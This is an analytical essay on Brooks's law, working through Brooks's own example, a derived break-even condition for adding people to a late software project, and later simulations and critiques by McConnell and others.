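# When adding people late still speeds up technical work

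## What Brooks's law claims and what it leaves open

Brooks's law is the rule of thumb that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." The American computer scientist Fred Brooks stated it in 1975 in "The Mythical Man-Month," the title essay of his book on running large programming projects. He had learned the subject at IBM, where he managed the development of the System/360 computers and then, from 1964 to 1965, of their operating system, OS/360. More than a thousand people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and the whole project took perhaps 5,000 person-years. In the book's anniversary edition, Brooks (1995) acknowledges that the system came out late, took more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate.

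One decision from those years shows the thinking Brooks was arguing against. The manager of architecture wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed, to write the system's external specifications with ten good people. The manager of the control program promised that his 150 people would finish on schedule, and pointed out that they would otherwise sit idle. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They ran three months late and did the work worse, and he guessed that the muddled specifications added a year to debugging. This is one man's memory of one case, and the 150 were not late arrivals, but Brooks was likewise using more people to try to save months.

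The man-month, the usual unit for estimating software work, makes adding people to shorten a schedule look sensible. Cost is proportional to the number of people times the number of months, but progress isn't, and most of "The Mythical Man-Month" explains why.

### Four curves

*The Mythical Man-Month* plots the time a job takes against the number of people on it, for four kinds of work. If the work divides perfectly and the workers never need to talk, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton, twice the people take half the time. If the work can't be divided at all, the curve is flat because adding people doesn't shorten the job. A pregnancy, for example, takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Brooks thought many software tasks were similar because debugging has sequential constraints, meaning that some steps can't begin until others have ended.

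Most work falls between reaping wheat, which can be divided freely among workers, and pregnancy, which can't be divided at all. When a job can be divided but the people doing it must communicate, adding people still shortens it, but by less than if people and months were interchangeable. When the parts of a job have complex interrelations, as Brooks argued they do in software construction, adding people shortens it only up to a point, beyond which a larger team takes longer.

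Brooks divided the work of communication into training and coordination. Each worker must learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. Nobody can do this learning for someone else, so the total training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. Coordination grows faster if each part of the task needs separate coordination with every other part. The effort then rises with the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n people. Doubling a team from five people to ten, for example, raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

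A little algebra (not in the essay) shows that these two costs bend the curve differently. Let the job itself need W person-months, let training cost t person-months per worker, and let each pair of workers use up c person-months over the life of the job. Adding these up and dividing by the number of people gives the time to finish:

T(n) = W/n + t + c(n − 1)/2

Training adds the same t whether the team is small or large, so it sets a minimum length for the schedule but cannot by itself make a bigger team slower. Only the coordination term rises with n, and it makes the schedule longer once n passes about √(2W/c). With invented values of W = 50 and c = 1, and no training time, five people need 12 months, ten need 9.5, and twenty need 12.

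Much therefore depends on the size of c, which Brooks didn't measure. He asserted that in software the effort of communication soon outweighs the gain from dividing the work. The nearest thing to data in his book comes from Joel Aron, a manager at IBM who studied nine large systems. Brooks reports that programmers produced about 10,000 instructions per person-year on systems with very few interactions among programmers and system parts, 5,000 where there were some, and 1,500 where there were many. But systems with many interactions are probably harder to build in other ways too, so communication may not explain the whole gap. Brooks raised a similar doubt about figures from Bell Laboratories, where the programs with larger teams had lower output per person. He asked whether the difficult programs had needed more people or had taken more work because more people were on them.

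The count of pairs is also a ceiling, since it assumes that everybody must deal with everybody. Brooks wrote the formula with an "if" in front of it, and five chapters later he described reducing the need for communication as the purpose of organization. Ten people of whom nine deal only with the tenth have nine links to keep up instead of 45. (He thought this kind of tree a barely passable picture of how people on a project really talk to each other, so the truth is somewhere above nine.)

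Brooks also didn't think that small teams were the answer to everything. He calculated that ten first-rate programmers would have needed ten years to build OS/360, even assuming that they were seven times as productive as ordinary programmers and that easier communication gave them a further factor of seven. By then the product might have been obsolete.

### What lateness adds

The four curves compare teams that keep one size from start to finish, so none of them shows a late addition. Where a curve falls, the bigger team finishes sooner. Enlarging a team halfway through creates extra work. An experienced person has to stop producing and teach. A job already divided among three people has to be divided again among five, which discards some finished work and lengthens the testing of the whole system. When Brooks summarized the book as a list of propositions in 1995, he gave three ways in which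 adding people increases the total effort: the work and disruption of dividing the job again, training, and added communication.

Popular retellings of Brooks's law tend to keep only the part about communication. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in an online glossary of hacker slang, explains the law by saying that the benefit of adding programmers grows in proportion to their number, while the work of communicating grows with the square of that number. This is a fair account of why a team can be too big, but it would apply just as well on the first day of a project, so it doesn't explain why the law is about late projects. Brooks's own worked example leaves out pairwise communication, and he still concludes that the product would be as late as if nobody had joined.

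Lateness also matters because of when managers discover it. Brooks's rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* allots a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing components and a quarter to testing the assembled system. Half the schedule is therefore testing, the stage that sequential constraints affect most. Brooks found that many projects stayed on schedule until system testing, so nobody knew of the trouble until close to the delivery date. Anyone added at that point arrives after most of the coding, which is the work most people imagine sharing out.

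There may also be a limit on how fast any team can absorb people. Brooks cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories that a large project can sustain growth of about 30 percent a year. Faster growth, in Vyssotsky's view, prevents the informal structure that people rely on to communicate from forming properly. The figure is an experienced manager's guess, and Brooks gives no data for it.

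### The law as an argument

Brooks's essay contains the material for an argument with five premises, though he never laid it out that way. The conclusion is that the enlarged team finishes later than the original team would have. Each exception that later writers have proposed depends on one or two of these premises being false.

| Premise | Exception that denies it |
|---|---|
| Newcomers produce little at first. | The newcomers already know the work. |
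| While they learn, newcomers take time from the people who do produce. | The newcomers already know the work. |
| Dividing the job anew wastes finished work and adds testing. | The work divides cleanly. |
| A larger team spends more of its effort on communication. | The tasks are independent. |
| Too little time remains for the newcomers to make up these losses. | Enough time remains. |

The other premises describe losses from adding people, while the premise about time compares those losses with what the newcomers contribute before the project ends. The conclusion depends on this comparison because a team can recover from a month of teaching or a week of redone work if the project lasts long enough. Communication can be an exception because it continues for as long as the team stays large. If it uses up more than the newcomers add, a longer project won't help.

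It also follows that an exception only has to bring the total loss below the newcomers' contribution, not eliminate any part of it. Meeting one exception may not be enough, though. A programmer who wrote half the system and has come back from another project needs very little teaching, but somebody must still find her work, and if her colleagues have already divided everything among themselves, they must divide it again. She fits in more easily if the system consists of modules, parts that a person can work on while knowing only how they connect to the rest. (Brooks at first rejected the idea of hiding the inside of each part from everyone but its programmer, but had accepted it by 1995.) Independent tasks separate the work further than modules do. Each has a result that is useful by itself, so nobody has to fit the pieces together afterwards, and the work is close to Brooks's wheat field.

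Adding people can't make a project finish sooner if each remaining step has to wait for the one before it and only one person at a time can do each step. This is true even if the newcomers know the work perfectly, need no teaching and never call a meeting. Such newcomers don't make the project later either, so Brooks's law in its literal form is false here.

### How strongly Brooks meant it

Brooks introduces the law in *The Mythical Man-Month* with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously". A few pages earlier, he wrote that adding people is the natural response when an essential project falls behind, and that, going by the four curves, this "may or may not help". In Brooks (1974), an extract with the same title that *Datamation* ran shortly before the book came out, he similarly wrote in the caption under the worked example that adding people to a late project "may not help". That claim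 is weaker than the law that adding people makes a late project later, and the example supports it better, since the product in the example is just as late as before.

Brooks follows the law with a qualification that people seldom quote. The number of months a project needs depends on its sequential constraints, and the largest number of people it can use depends on how many independent subtasks it has. Brooks wrote that a manager can use these two quantities to work out schedules with fewer people and more months, but no workable ones with more people and fewer months. In context, this rules out going past the two limits, not every attempt to save time by adding staff. A late project with six people and ten independent subtasks has not reached its limit on people, so the passage does not rule out adding a seventh, though the drawbacks of bringing someone in late still apply.

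Brooks returned to the question twenty years later, in 1995, after reading simulation studies in which late additions always raised the cost of a project but did not always delay it. He called the law "intentionally simplistic" but still defended it as the best "zeroth-order approximation to the truth". In mathematics, a zeroth-order approximation is a constant that ignores the effect of every variable. Brooks offered the law only as a warning to managers against making the instinctive fix without thinking. He also acknowledged that he had little evidence for his verdict. He had spent the intervening years at a university, working on small projects, and was struck by how few of the book's propositions anyone had gone on to prove or disprove. His verdict is best taken as an experienced person's considered opinion about what to assume before knowing anything about a particular project.

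### Later than what?

In Brooks's law, "late" and "later" refer to different comparisons. A project is late when it is behind its plan. Adding people makes it later if the enlarged team finishes after the original team would have finished on its own. *The Mythical Man-Month* explicitly compares the outcome of adding people with that of rescheduling and keeping the original three people.

The two comparisons can easily give opposite answers. Suppose the plan called for delivery in June, the original team would have needed until October, and the project delivers in August with extra people. The project is two months behind its plan, but the extra people saved two months, so they helped in the sense that matters for testing the law. Extra people also help if a deadline cannot move and the larger team gets more done by then than the smaller one would have, though in neither case is the work necessarily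 cheaper.

Nobody observes the October finish in this comparison. The manager sees only a June promise and an August delivery, and may well conclude that Brooks was right. For the same reason, a project that added people and then met its date is weak evidence against him, since the original team might have met it too. The dates are also comparable only if the finished work is equally good. Brooks predicted a poorer product as well as a later one, and a team has not saved two months if it delivers in August by skipping tests it would have run before an October finish.

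## The break-even condition for adding people

In the worked example in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a manager estimates a job at 12 person-months and gives it to three people for four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. The team reaches the first milestone after two months instead of one. The manager insists on the original delivery date, the end of month 4, and considers adding people.

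Suppose the manager underestimated only the first stage. Nine person-months of work remain, and the three people will finish at month 5 if left alone. Finishing by month 4 would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the three experienced people spends month 3 training them. Brooks counts this as three unplanned person-months, one for the trainer and one for each newcomer. The other two experienced people do two person-months of work that month, which leaves seven. The five trained people finish the rest in 1.4 months, so the project ends at month 4.4.

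That misses the planned date but beats month 5 by more than two weeks. Brooks nevertheless concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined, because dividing the job again would waste work and require extra testing, leaving "substantially more" than seven person-months at month 3. He didn't calculate how much more, but his conclusion implies a figure. Five people can do ten person-months of work in months 4 and 5, so if they finish only at month 5, dividing the job again must have added three person-months of work. If they finish even later, as Brooks's law predicts, it must have added more than three.

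Three person-months is a large loss for a project this small. To lose that much, the team would have to redo half the work it did to reach its first milestone, which took six person-months. Or it would have to double the final system test, which takes a quarter of the schedule under Brooks's rule of thumb, or do some of both. Brooks may well have seen losses on this scale at IBM, but he gives no evidence that a team of three would suffer them.

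### Four more people, or six

Brooks also says that, counting training alone, the manager would have to add four people instead of two to finish by month 4. This is correct if one experienced person can teach four newcomers in the month it takes to teach two. Seven person-months of work then remain after month 3, and seven people finish them in a month. But if four newcomers need twice as much teaching as two, a second experienced person must stop work to teach. Eight person-months then remain, and the team misses the date by about four days. To meet it, the manager would have to add six people and have all three experienced people teach throughout month 3.

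Some teams give all the teaching to one person. A reader's comment on *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law*, a 2014 post on the software blog Shape of Code, describes a practice called "Child Care", in which one experienced person answers all the newcomers' questions so that nobody else has to. The commenter thought it could work if that person knew the whole project well enough and the newcomers' tasks were almost simple enough to do unaided.

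Brooks left a harsher version of the example as an exercise for the reader. This time every stage takes twice as long as the manager estimated, so 18 person-months remain at the end of month 2, and the original three people would finish at the end of month 8. Finishing by the end of month 4 would take nine people, so the manager adds six. If each newcomer takes half of an experienced person's time, all three experienced people spend month 3 teaching and nobody makes progress. The nine people then finish in two months, at the end of month 5. They miss the planned date by a month but finish three months before the original team would have.

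Brooks had no doubt that the original three people would have delivered sooner. On these figures, the larger team would deliver later only if dividing the job again took more than 27 person-months, and the whole job takes only 24. He may have been thinking of further additions. The team has nothing to show for month 3, and Brooks warned that managers in this position are tempted to add still more people, who would also need teaching. With a single addition of six people, however, the larger team would finish well before the original three unless it lost most of its output to coordination.

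### The general condition

The same reasoning gives a condition for any project. The algebra below is not in Brooks's essay, though it uses the costs he described.

Suppose N experienced people have T0 months of work left, or N × T0 person-months, when k people join them. Each newcomer takes a months, the assimilation time, to reach full output. Until then, assume that newcomers produce nothing and that each takes up a share m of one experienced person's time, the mentoring load. The team therefore does a(N − mk) person-months of work during assimilation.

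Afterwards all N + k people are productive, but they lose some output to the extra communication. The coordination factor, e, is the share of output they keep, so they do e(N + k) person-months of work each month. Dividing the job again also adds R person-months of work, the repartitioning loss, which includes any extra testing.

The enlarged team finishes sooner if, by the time the original team would have finished, it can do more than the original work plus R:

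a(N − mk) + (T0 − a) × e(N + k) > N × T0 + R

Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

**(T0 − a) × [e(N + k) − N] > R + m × k × a**

The left side is the gain from adding people, which is the time left after the newcomers have learned the work multiplied by the larger team's extra output per month. The right side is the loss the team must make up in that time, from repartitioning the work and from experienced people spending time teaching. The newcomers' unproductive time isn't on the right because subtracting a from T0 already accounts for it.

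In Brooks's example, N is 3, k is 2, T0 is 3 months and a is 1 month. One trainer for two newcomers makes m equal to 0.5, and e is 1 because he left out coordination overhead. The left side is 4 person-months and the right side is R + 1, so adding the two people helps if R is below 3. The time saved is the difference between the two sides divided by the larger team's monthly output. With no repartitioning loss, that is 3/5 of a month, which matches the finish at month 4.4.

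When coordination costs nothing, the condition becomes much simpler:

T0 > a(1 + m) + R/k

The remaining time must cover the assimilation time, an allowance for teaching, and each newcomer's share of the repartitioning loss, R/k. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the original team, provided that there are enough experienced people to do the teaching. Adding more people would reduce each newcomer's share if R stayed the same, but R is unlikely to stay the same as k grows. Brooks pointed out that a team of seven needs a different kind of organization and division of tasks from a team of three.

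Team size matters again once coordination reduces output, because the reduction applies to the existing people as well as the newcomers. The larger team must still produce more per month than the original one, so e must be greater than N/(N + k). If two people join a team of three, the new team must keep more than 60 percent of its nominal output. The threshold rises to 94 percent for a team of thirty, though two extra people would presumably disrupt a team that size much less.

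Simpler versions of the condition already existed. The post on Shape of Code derives one for a single newcomer, which is the condition above without R or e. The time left after training must exceed the training effort divided by the newcomer's output per unit of time. *Pair Programming and the Factors Affecting Brooks' Law*, a master's thesis by Shukla (2002) based on an earlier mathematical model by Stutzke, states in words that late additions can work if they add enough useful effort to meet the desired schedule. Shukla concluded from surveys and modelling that pair programming, in which two people work together at one computer, reduces both assimilation and mentoring time.

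### When the deadline cannot move

When the question is how much a team can get done by a fixed date, the same condition applies, with T0 replaced by D, the time left before the deadline. If D is shorter than the assimilation time, adding people can only reduce what the team gets done.

The two questions can have different answers for the same project. In Brooks's example, two months remain before the promised date, so D is 2 and the gain is 2 person-months. The newcomers increase the amount done by month 4 only if R is below 1, but they make the project finish earlier if R is below 3. If R is 2, the enlarged team has done less by month 4 than the original three people would have. It catches up at month 4.5 and finishes at month 4.8, about six days earlier than the original team would have.

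### What would change the answer

The table starts from Brooks's example and changes one quantity at a time until adding two people neither saves nor loses time. Brooks gave no value for R, the repartitioning loss, so the table shows results for losses of zero and 2 person-months.

| Quantity changed | Value in the example | Break-even value if R = 0 | Break-even value if R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
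| Assimilation time, a | 1 month | 2 months | 1.33 months |
| Mentoring load, m | 0.5 | None possible | 1 |
| Coordination factor, e | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Repartitioning loss, R | Not given | 3 person-months | 3 person-months |

The additions stop helping when a, m or R rises above its break-even value, or when e falls below it.

Without a repartitioning loss, adding people saves time no matter how much the experienced people have to teach. In the worst case, all three of them teach for the whole of month 3. The five people then have nine person-months of work left and finish at month 4.8, still earlier than the original team would have. But with a repartitioning loss of 2 person-months, adding people stops helping once each newcomer needs a full-time teacher.

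In Lee's (2020) model, the output of N workers grows in proportion to N, while the output lost to coordination grows in proportion to N², roughly as the number of pairs does. For e to fall to 0.7 when a team grows from three people to five, the larger team would have to lose about half of its output to coordination, and the original team would already have been losing about 30 percent. That seems high for five people working on one job. But if R is 2, e only has to fall to 0.9, which happens when the team of five loses a little over a fifth of its output. That is much easier to believe.

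Of these quantities, R has the least evidence behind it. Brooks (1995) noted that two later models of late additions, by Abdel-Hamid and Madnick and by Stutzke, leave it out. He objected that he had often found dividing the work again "non trivial". This suggests that R is more than zero, but it doesn't show whether R is close to three person-months.

### Is a month of training too much?

In the best-known attack on Brooks's example, *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, McConnell (1999) called its assimilation time, a month of training, "absurdly conservative", meaning far too long. He asked how three people could have done enough work in two months for newcomers to need a whole month to learn it. He accepted that teaching takes productive time, but thought the loss far too small to make Brooks's law true.

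The objection has some force. If training takes a week instead of a month and nothing else goes wrong, the five people finish just before month 4 and meet the original date. Repartitioning would then have to waste about 5.25 person-months, rather than 3, to cancel their gain, which is nearly all the effort the team had spent by the time the newcomers arrived.

But McConnell's estimate of what newcomers must learn may be too low. In a reply to a comment, the Shape of Code blogger argued that what takes newcomers time is learning the assumptions and aims behind the code, rather than the code itself, and that this knowledge may be scattered around the team. Three people can make many decisions about those assumptions and aims in two months, particularly at the start of a project. The same post suggests that training probably took a lot of effort on the project Brooks had in mind because almost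 everything about it was new. Neither McConnell nor Brooks measured how long training took, and the blogger looked for data on training in software projects but found none that applied.

For Brooks's law to be true, all the losses from adding people must together exceed what the new people eventually contribute. McConnell wrote that the effort lost to training must exceed that contribution, which is too strict. In his argument about training, he doesn't estimate the loss from dividing the work again. Brooks had, in a sense, already answered the objection. His essay says that adding four people would meet the date only if the manager ignored repartitioning and extra system testing, so he clearly regarded training as only part of the loss.

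Still, this answer doesn't make the example work, because the newcomers save more than half a month even with a full month of training. Brooks's conclusion therefore depends entirely on a repartitioning loss that he never estimated. McConnell didn't need to dispute the length of the training to show that it couldn't account for the delay. In *A theorem of software engineering*, the computer scientist Meyer (2019) called McConnell's article a "definitive refutation" of the law, but its argument about training shows only that the example doesn't prove the law. Adding people would still delay a project with a large enough repartitioning loss, as Brooks predicted.

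### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that newcomers produce nothing until the assimilation time is over and then work at full output. Real newcomers improve gradually. If each produces an average share g of full output while learning, then m − g replaces m in the condition. If output rises steadily from zero to full, g is 0.5, and the two newcomers in Brooks's example exactly make up for the trainer's lost work. The project then ends at month 4.2 if there is no repartitioning loss. McGill University's *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development*, a course exercise that also starts with three experienced people, sets newcomers' output at two-thirds of an experienced person's. At that value of g, adding the two newcomers in Brooks's example saves time unless R exceeds about 4.3 person-months. However, the two-thirds figure is an assumption of the exercise and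 isn't based on measurements.

Mistakes have the opposite effect. McConnell recalled new hires whose errors set a whole project back, and the formula has no separate term for this. One could add the repairs to R, but they may take longer than expected. Brooks (1995) put the chance that fixing one defect introduces another at 20 to 50 percent. If each fix that introduces a defect introduces only one, a single mistake needs 1.25 to 2 fixes on average.

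The formula also assumes that newcomers eventually produce as much as the people already on the project. The post on Shape of Code mentions differences of five to one between software developers, and Brooks (1995) cites a study in which very good programmers were ten times as productive as poor ones with the same training and experience. In Brooks's example, if R is zero, two newcomers who reach a quarter of an experienced person's output just repay the time spent teaching them. If they reach only a fifth, they make the project slightly later. Two newcomers who are each twice as productive as the existing staff would still help if the repartitioning loss were less than 7 person-months.

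Teaching can also delay a project by more than the hours the teacher spends on it, because colleagues may be waiting for her work while she answers questions. The post on Shape of Code points out that a record of every conversation with a newcomer would miss these delays, and suggests that adding many people at once could bring a project to a halt as small delays spread. The mentoring load therefore probably rises with the number of newcomers, but the formula keeps it constant.

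The formula assumes that the original team stays intact, but people may leave, and replacing them takes time. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) found in a simulation that turnover and the speed of hiring and assimilation could raise both the cost and the length of a software project. The formula also starts counting when the newcomers arrive, so if recruiting takes a month, a manager who has three months of work left when she decides to hire must use two months for T0.

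The formula also assumes that people can share all the remaining work. Cook (2016), in *optimal team size*, gives a formula in which only a fraction of the work can be done in parallel. Finally, the manager has to know T0, but McConnell argued that managers of late projects usually have far more work left than they think.

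## How much time remains: early additions and misjudged lateness

People who defend late additions usually say that the newcomers must join early. An addition is early if the original team would need longer to finish than the break-even time, which is how long newcomers take to make up for the work lost by adding them. This doesn't depend on how long ago the project started or what share of the schedule has passed. If extra coordination takes no time, the break-even time is a(1 + m) + R/k months from the day the newcomers arrive.

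If the break-even time is four months, extra people can't help a three-month project, even if they join the day after it starts. They can still help a three-year project that is on schedule after 27 months, because nine months remain. McConnell wrote that Brooks's law doesn't apply when two people join a 12-month project at the end of month 2, because that is still early. In Brooks's example, two people also join at the end of month 2, but only three months of work remain.

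A project's age matters indirectly because, as work goes on, newcomers have more to learn and the team loses more finished work if it divides the job again. The break-even time therefore tends to grow while the remaining time shrinks. Some organizations plan their growth around this. McConnell notes that NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory recommended starting with a small senior staff and adding people once most of the requirements and architecture work was done.

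### What the simulations found

Several researchers have tested Brooks's law with system dynamics, a kind of simulation that calculates step by step how quantities such as the number of experienced staff and the amount of work left affect each other. The method suits the question because a researcher can simulate the same project with and without the extra people.

Abdel-Hamid (1989), in *The dynamics of software project staffing*, used such a model to reproduce the staffing of an actual project and test how far people and months were interchangeable on it. He and Madnick extended the work in a 1991 book, *Software Project Dynamics*, which Brooks considered the best treatment of his law. According to Brooks's summary in *The Mythical Man-Month*, they modelled a medium-sized applications project, gave new people a learning curve, and varied how many joined and when. Adding people to a late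 project always made it more costly but did not always make it finish later. The newcomers always slowed the work at first, and the project took weeks to recover, so adding them early was much safer.

The algebra of the break-even condition produces the same pattern. With no coordination loss, the enlarged team spends R + a × k × (1 + m) more person-months than the original team would have. These go on repartitioning, on the newcomers' unproductive months and on teaching. In Brooks's example, with R at zero, they come to the three unplanned person-months that he counted himself. The remaining time, T0, doesn't appear in the expression, so the team pays this price whether three months remain or thirty. The effect on the finish date does depend on T0. ("Always more costly" assumes that newcomers are no more productive than the people already there. A few brilliant ones might save money too.)

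The results also depend heavily on the values a researcher puts in. The staffing rates in Abdel-Hamid's turnover simulation, for example, could add as much as 40 to 60 percent to a project's cost and length. A safe date for adding people to one project is therefore a poor guide for another where people learn more slowly.

Stutzke's 1994 model is simpler, but he checked it against a real project. Brooks reports that Stutzke analysed in detail how new workers are assimilated, including the time mentors spend away from their own tasks, and considered alternatives to hiring, especially overtime. The project's managers had doubled their staff after a slip midway through the schedule and still delivered on the original date.

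This is good evidence that a large addition can work. But one success can't show how often such additions succeed, and Brooks gives no figures for the project's size or length. The original team might also have caught up by working longer hours, though that seems unlikely after a slip bad enough to make managers double the staff.

### What the models leave out

Brooks faults both models for ignoring repartitioning. Stutzke also left out the added communication in a larger team, which he considered a second-order effect, meaning one small enough to ignore in a first calculation. Brooks first credits Abdel-Hamid and Madnick with accounting for this extra communication, then says on the next page that it isn't clear whether or how they did.

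Leaving out repartitioning makes the break-even time too short by R/k months, where R is the person-months lost to repartitioning and k is the number of newcomers. If adding two people loses 2 person-months, they need one more month to make up the loss. That month could determine whether adding people helps in Brooks's small example, but it would matter little on a project with a year left. So the finding that late additions don't always cause delay still holds, although the safe period for adding people ends sooner than the models imply.

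The loss from communication may be more serious because it lasts as long as the team stays large. The table gives the break-even time when two people join Brooks's team of three, assuming they take a month to assimilate and share one trainer.

| Coordination factor, e | Break-even time if R = 0 | Break-even time if R = 2 person-months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 0.9 | 1.7 months | 3 months |
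| 0.8 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 0.7 | 3 months | 7 months |
| 0.6 | Never | Never |

Stutzke's view is reasonable if the team loses a tenth of its output or less to coordination and repartitioning takes no effort, because the newcomers need only about five extra days to break even. But the two losses compound. Repartitioning adds one month to the break-even time when the team loses no output to coordination and four months when it keeps only 70 percent of its output. A model that leaves out both losses could be badly wrong about a team that has both.

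Stutzke's test project is a partial answer to this criticism. Its managers met their date even though they had to divide the work among twice as many people and those people had to talk to each other, whether or not the model included that effort. Doubling a team also leaves a fair amount of room for coordination losses, because the larger team produces more per month than before as long as it keeps over half of its nominal output.

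### The last date for adding people

Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999), in *Brooks' Law Revisited*, simulated many arrangements of tasks to study sequential constraints. They agreed with Abdel-Hamid and Madnick that late additions always raise the cost, but found that the additions delay a project only when the sequential constraints among its tasks reach a certain degree. They also found that each project has a date before which a manager can still rescue the schedule by adding enough people.

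Sequential constraints make adding people riskier because a newcomer who has finished training may still have to wait for someone else to complete a step. Until then, the team gets no benefit from the time it spent training her. Late additions can also cause delay when every remaining task is independent, because someone who arrives a week before the end can't do enough work to make up for a month of teaching.

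A date like T exists even without sequential constraints, as a little more algebra shows. Suppose the deadline is D months away and the original team would need T0 months, which is longer. The team is short by N × (T0 − D) person-months, plus whatever repartitioning adds. If coordination costs nothing, the number of newcomers it needs is:

k = [N × (T0 − D) + R] / [D − a(1 + m)]

The bottom of the fraction shrinks as the deadline approaches. When D falls to a(1 + m), no number of newcomers is enough.

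Suppose a team of ten will finish three months late if no one is added, which leaves it 30 person-months short. Assume newcomers need two months to assimilate, each takes up half of an experienced person's time, and repartitioning the work takes no time.

| Time left before the deadline | Newcomers needed if they were productive at once | Newcomers needed with learning and teaching |
|---|---|---|
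| 9 months | 4 | 5 |
| 6 months | 5 | 10 |
| 4 months | 8 | 30 |

The last row is impossible because thirty newcomers would need fifteen teachers and the team has only ten people. So the manager's last chance comes four and a half months before the deadline, when she could add twenty people and have all ten experienced people teach for two months. Few managers would take that risk, and any coordination loss would make the plan fail.

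Gordon and Lamb (1977), in *Datamation*, recommended adding more people than seem necessary, and adding them early. The example supports both parts of the advice. A manager who divides the missing work by the months left gets the figures in the middle column, and hires too few people every time. She hires one too few with nine months left and five too few with six months left.

Hiring too few people and adding the rest later is worse than hiring enough at once. In the harsher version of Brooks's example, three people have 18 person-months of work left at the end of month 2. Suppose the team loses 2 person-months to repartitioning the work each time it hires. If four people join immediately, the project ends at month 5.7. If two join immediately and two more a month later, it ends at month 6.3, a delay of about 17 days, because the team divides the work twice and the second pair starts learning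 later.

A manager should follow this advice only up to a point, because the calculation leaves out the extra coordination a larger team needs. Adding ten newcomers to a team of ten raises the number of pairs of people from 45 to 190. Nine months before the deadline, following the advice means adding one person more than simple division gives, which is a small precaution. At six months it means adding twice as many people as simple division gives, and whether that is justified depends on how well the enlarged team can coordinate.

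### A simulation with its numbers on show

In *Sociology in Software Engineering*, Caulfield, Kohli and Maj (2004) model a project in which eight developers have 90 person-months of work. New hires produce at 50 percent of capacity for two months, 75 percent for the next four, and 95 percent after that. Everybody loses a tenth of the week to personal matters and a further 2.5 percent for each colleague they coordinate with. The team must redo a tenth of finished work. People also resign, and replacements can take two months to arrive.

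A standard estimating method predicts that the job will take about 12 months, but the simulated team needs just over 24. This is partly because, with these losses, its eight people start by producing only about 4.7 person-months of work a month.

In month 8 the manager realises that the project will miss its date and decides to hire four more developers, who start in month 10. Caulfield and colleagues found that this brought the finish forward "only marginally", and that doubling the staff instead gained just one month more. They proposed rewording Brooks's law to say that adding people may not make a late project later but will help only marginally.

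The first half of this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Caulfield and colleagues describe how teaching diverts experienced staff, but their productivity calculation leaves out both this and the repartitioning of work. A new hire who coordinates with five colleagues takes up a total of 12.5 percent of one person's week and produces about 39 percent of a full week's output. The team therefore gains from the first day, and the newcomers could hardly have delayed the project, no matter when they joined.

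The second half is harder to understand. Fourteen months of work remained when the four developers arrived. On the stated assumptions, they would do about 36 person-months of work in that time, more than a third of the job, before allowing for resignations and the time they take from colleagues. That should save several months. Perhaps Caulfield and colleagues called the gain marginal because the project still finished long after its 12-month date, but missing that date doesn't show whether the newcomers helped.

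The example also shows why the share of the schedule elapsed is a poor measure of how early people are added. When the manager decided to hire, two-thirds of the planned time had passed, but only a third of the time the project would actually take.

### Later than managers think

McConnell argued in 1999 that many late projects are in this position without their managers realizing it. He cites Cole (1995), who found that about half the managers of runaway projects in Britain, those more than 30 percent over schedule or budget, had tried adding people anyway. When such a project slips again, the developers blame the newcomers, but McConnell thought this blame was usually misplaced.

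He described a typical case. In month 9 of a project scheduled to take 12 months, the manager proposes adding two people. The developers reply that they are 75 percent done and that newcomers would only delay them. In month 11 they admit that they will miss the date, so the manager adds two people and moves the release to month 14. The product ships in month 16 with much less functionality than planned.

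This example may not confirm Brooks's law because, as McConnell pointed out, nobody had a sound basis for promising month 14. He cited a survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, in which the average business software project overran its schedule by 120 percent. At that rate, a 12-month project would take more than 26 months, though a few disastrous projects can pull up an average, so this is not a forecast for any particular one. He also described projects that slip by three weeks, then keep slipping for six months or more. The manager doesn't hire at the first slip because three weeks is too short for anyone to become useful, and six months later she regrets not hiring.

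McConnell said that no one could know what would have happened without the two newcomers in his example, but the break-even time gives a better answer. It is how long newcomers take to contribute as much work as the team lost by adding them. If the team is still working after that time, the newcomers have brought the finish closer.

The two people in McConnell's example joined about five months before the product shipped. Suppose each took up half of an experienced person's time while learning and caused one person-month of repartitioning loss. If they needed two months to assimilate, the break-even time was four months, and they made the release earlier. If they needed three months, it was five and a half, and they made the release slightly later. The additions could therefore have either sped up or delayed the release, but they were certainly not the clear failure that the developers took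 them for.

### When has the safe period ended?

The weakness in McConnell's argument is that a manager who doesn't know how much work is left doesn't know when it is too late to add people. Baker (1992), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Effects of Software Size Increase*, describes the "90% syndrome", in which programmers' estimates of the work completed rise as planned to 80 or 90 percent and then barely move until the task is done. McConnell similarly says that people on most projects think throughout the last half of the project that it is 90 percent complete.

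If projects really do look 90 percent complete for the second half of their duration, a 16-month project looks that way from month 8 until it ships. With a break-even time of four months, adding people would help before month 12 and do harm after it, but the manager would hear the same progress report before and after that date. On an eight-month project, adding people would do harm throughout the period in which the project looked nearly finished. A manager who has learned that "three weeks left" usually means six months will be right several times, but will eventually be wrong when only three weeks remain.

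McConnell nevertheless concluded that the circumstances in which adding people backfires are "easily identified and avoided". This may be true of well-tracked projects, whose managers, he said, know better when they can safely add staff. It is hard to reconcile with his claim that poor tracking is nearly universal in chaotic projects, which he thought were the vast majority. He advised managers of chaotic projects to go ahead and add people, which relies on those projects having the usual amount of hidden work left.

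Adding people to a chaotic project is also a less favourable bet than McConnell made it sound. He said well-run projects have better documentation and designs, which make the work easier to divide and newcomers easier to train. Chaotic projects lack these advantages, so their newcomers take longer to make up for the time lost in adding them. Such a project probably has more time left than its manager believes, but McConnell didn't compare that extra time with the extra time its newcomers need.

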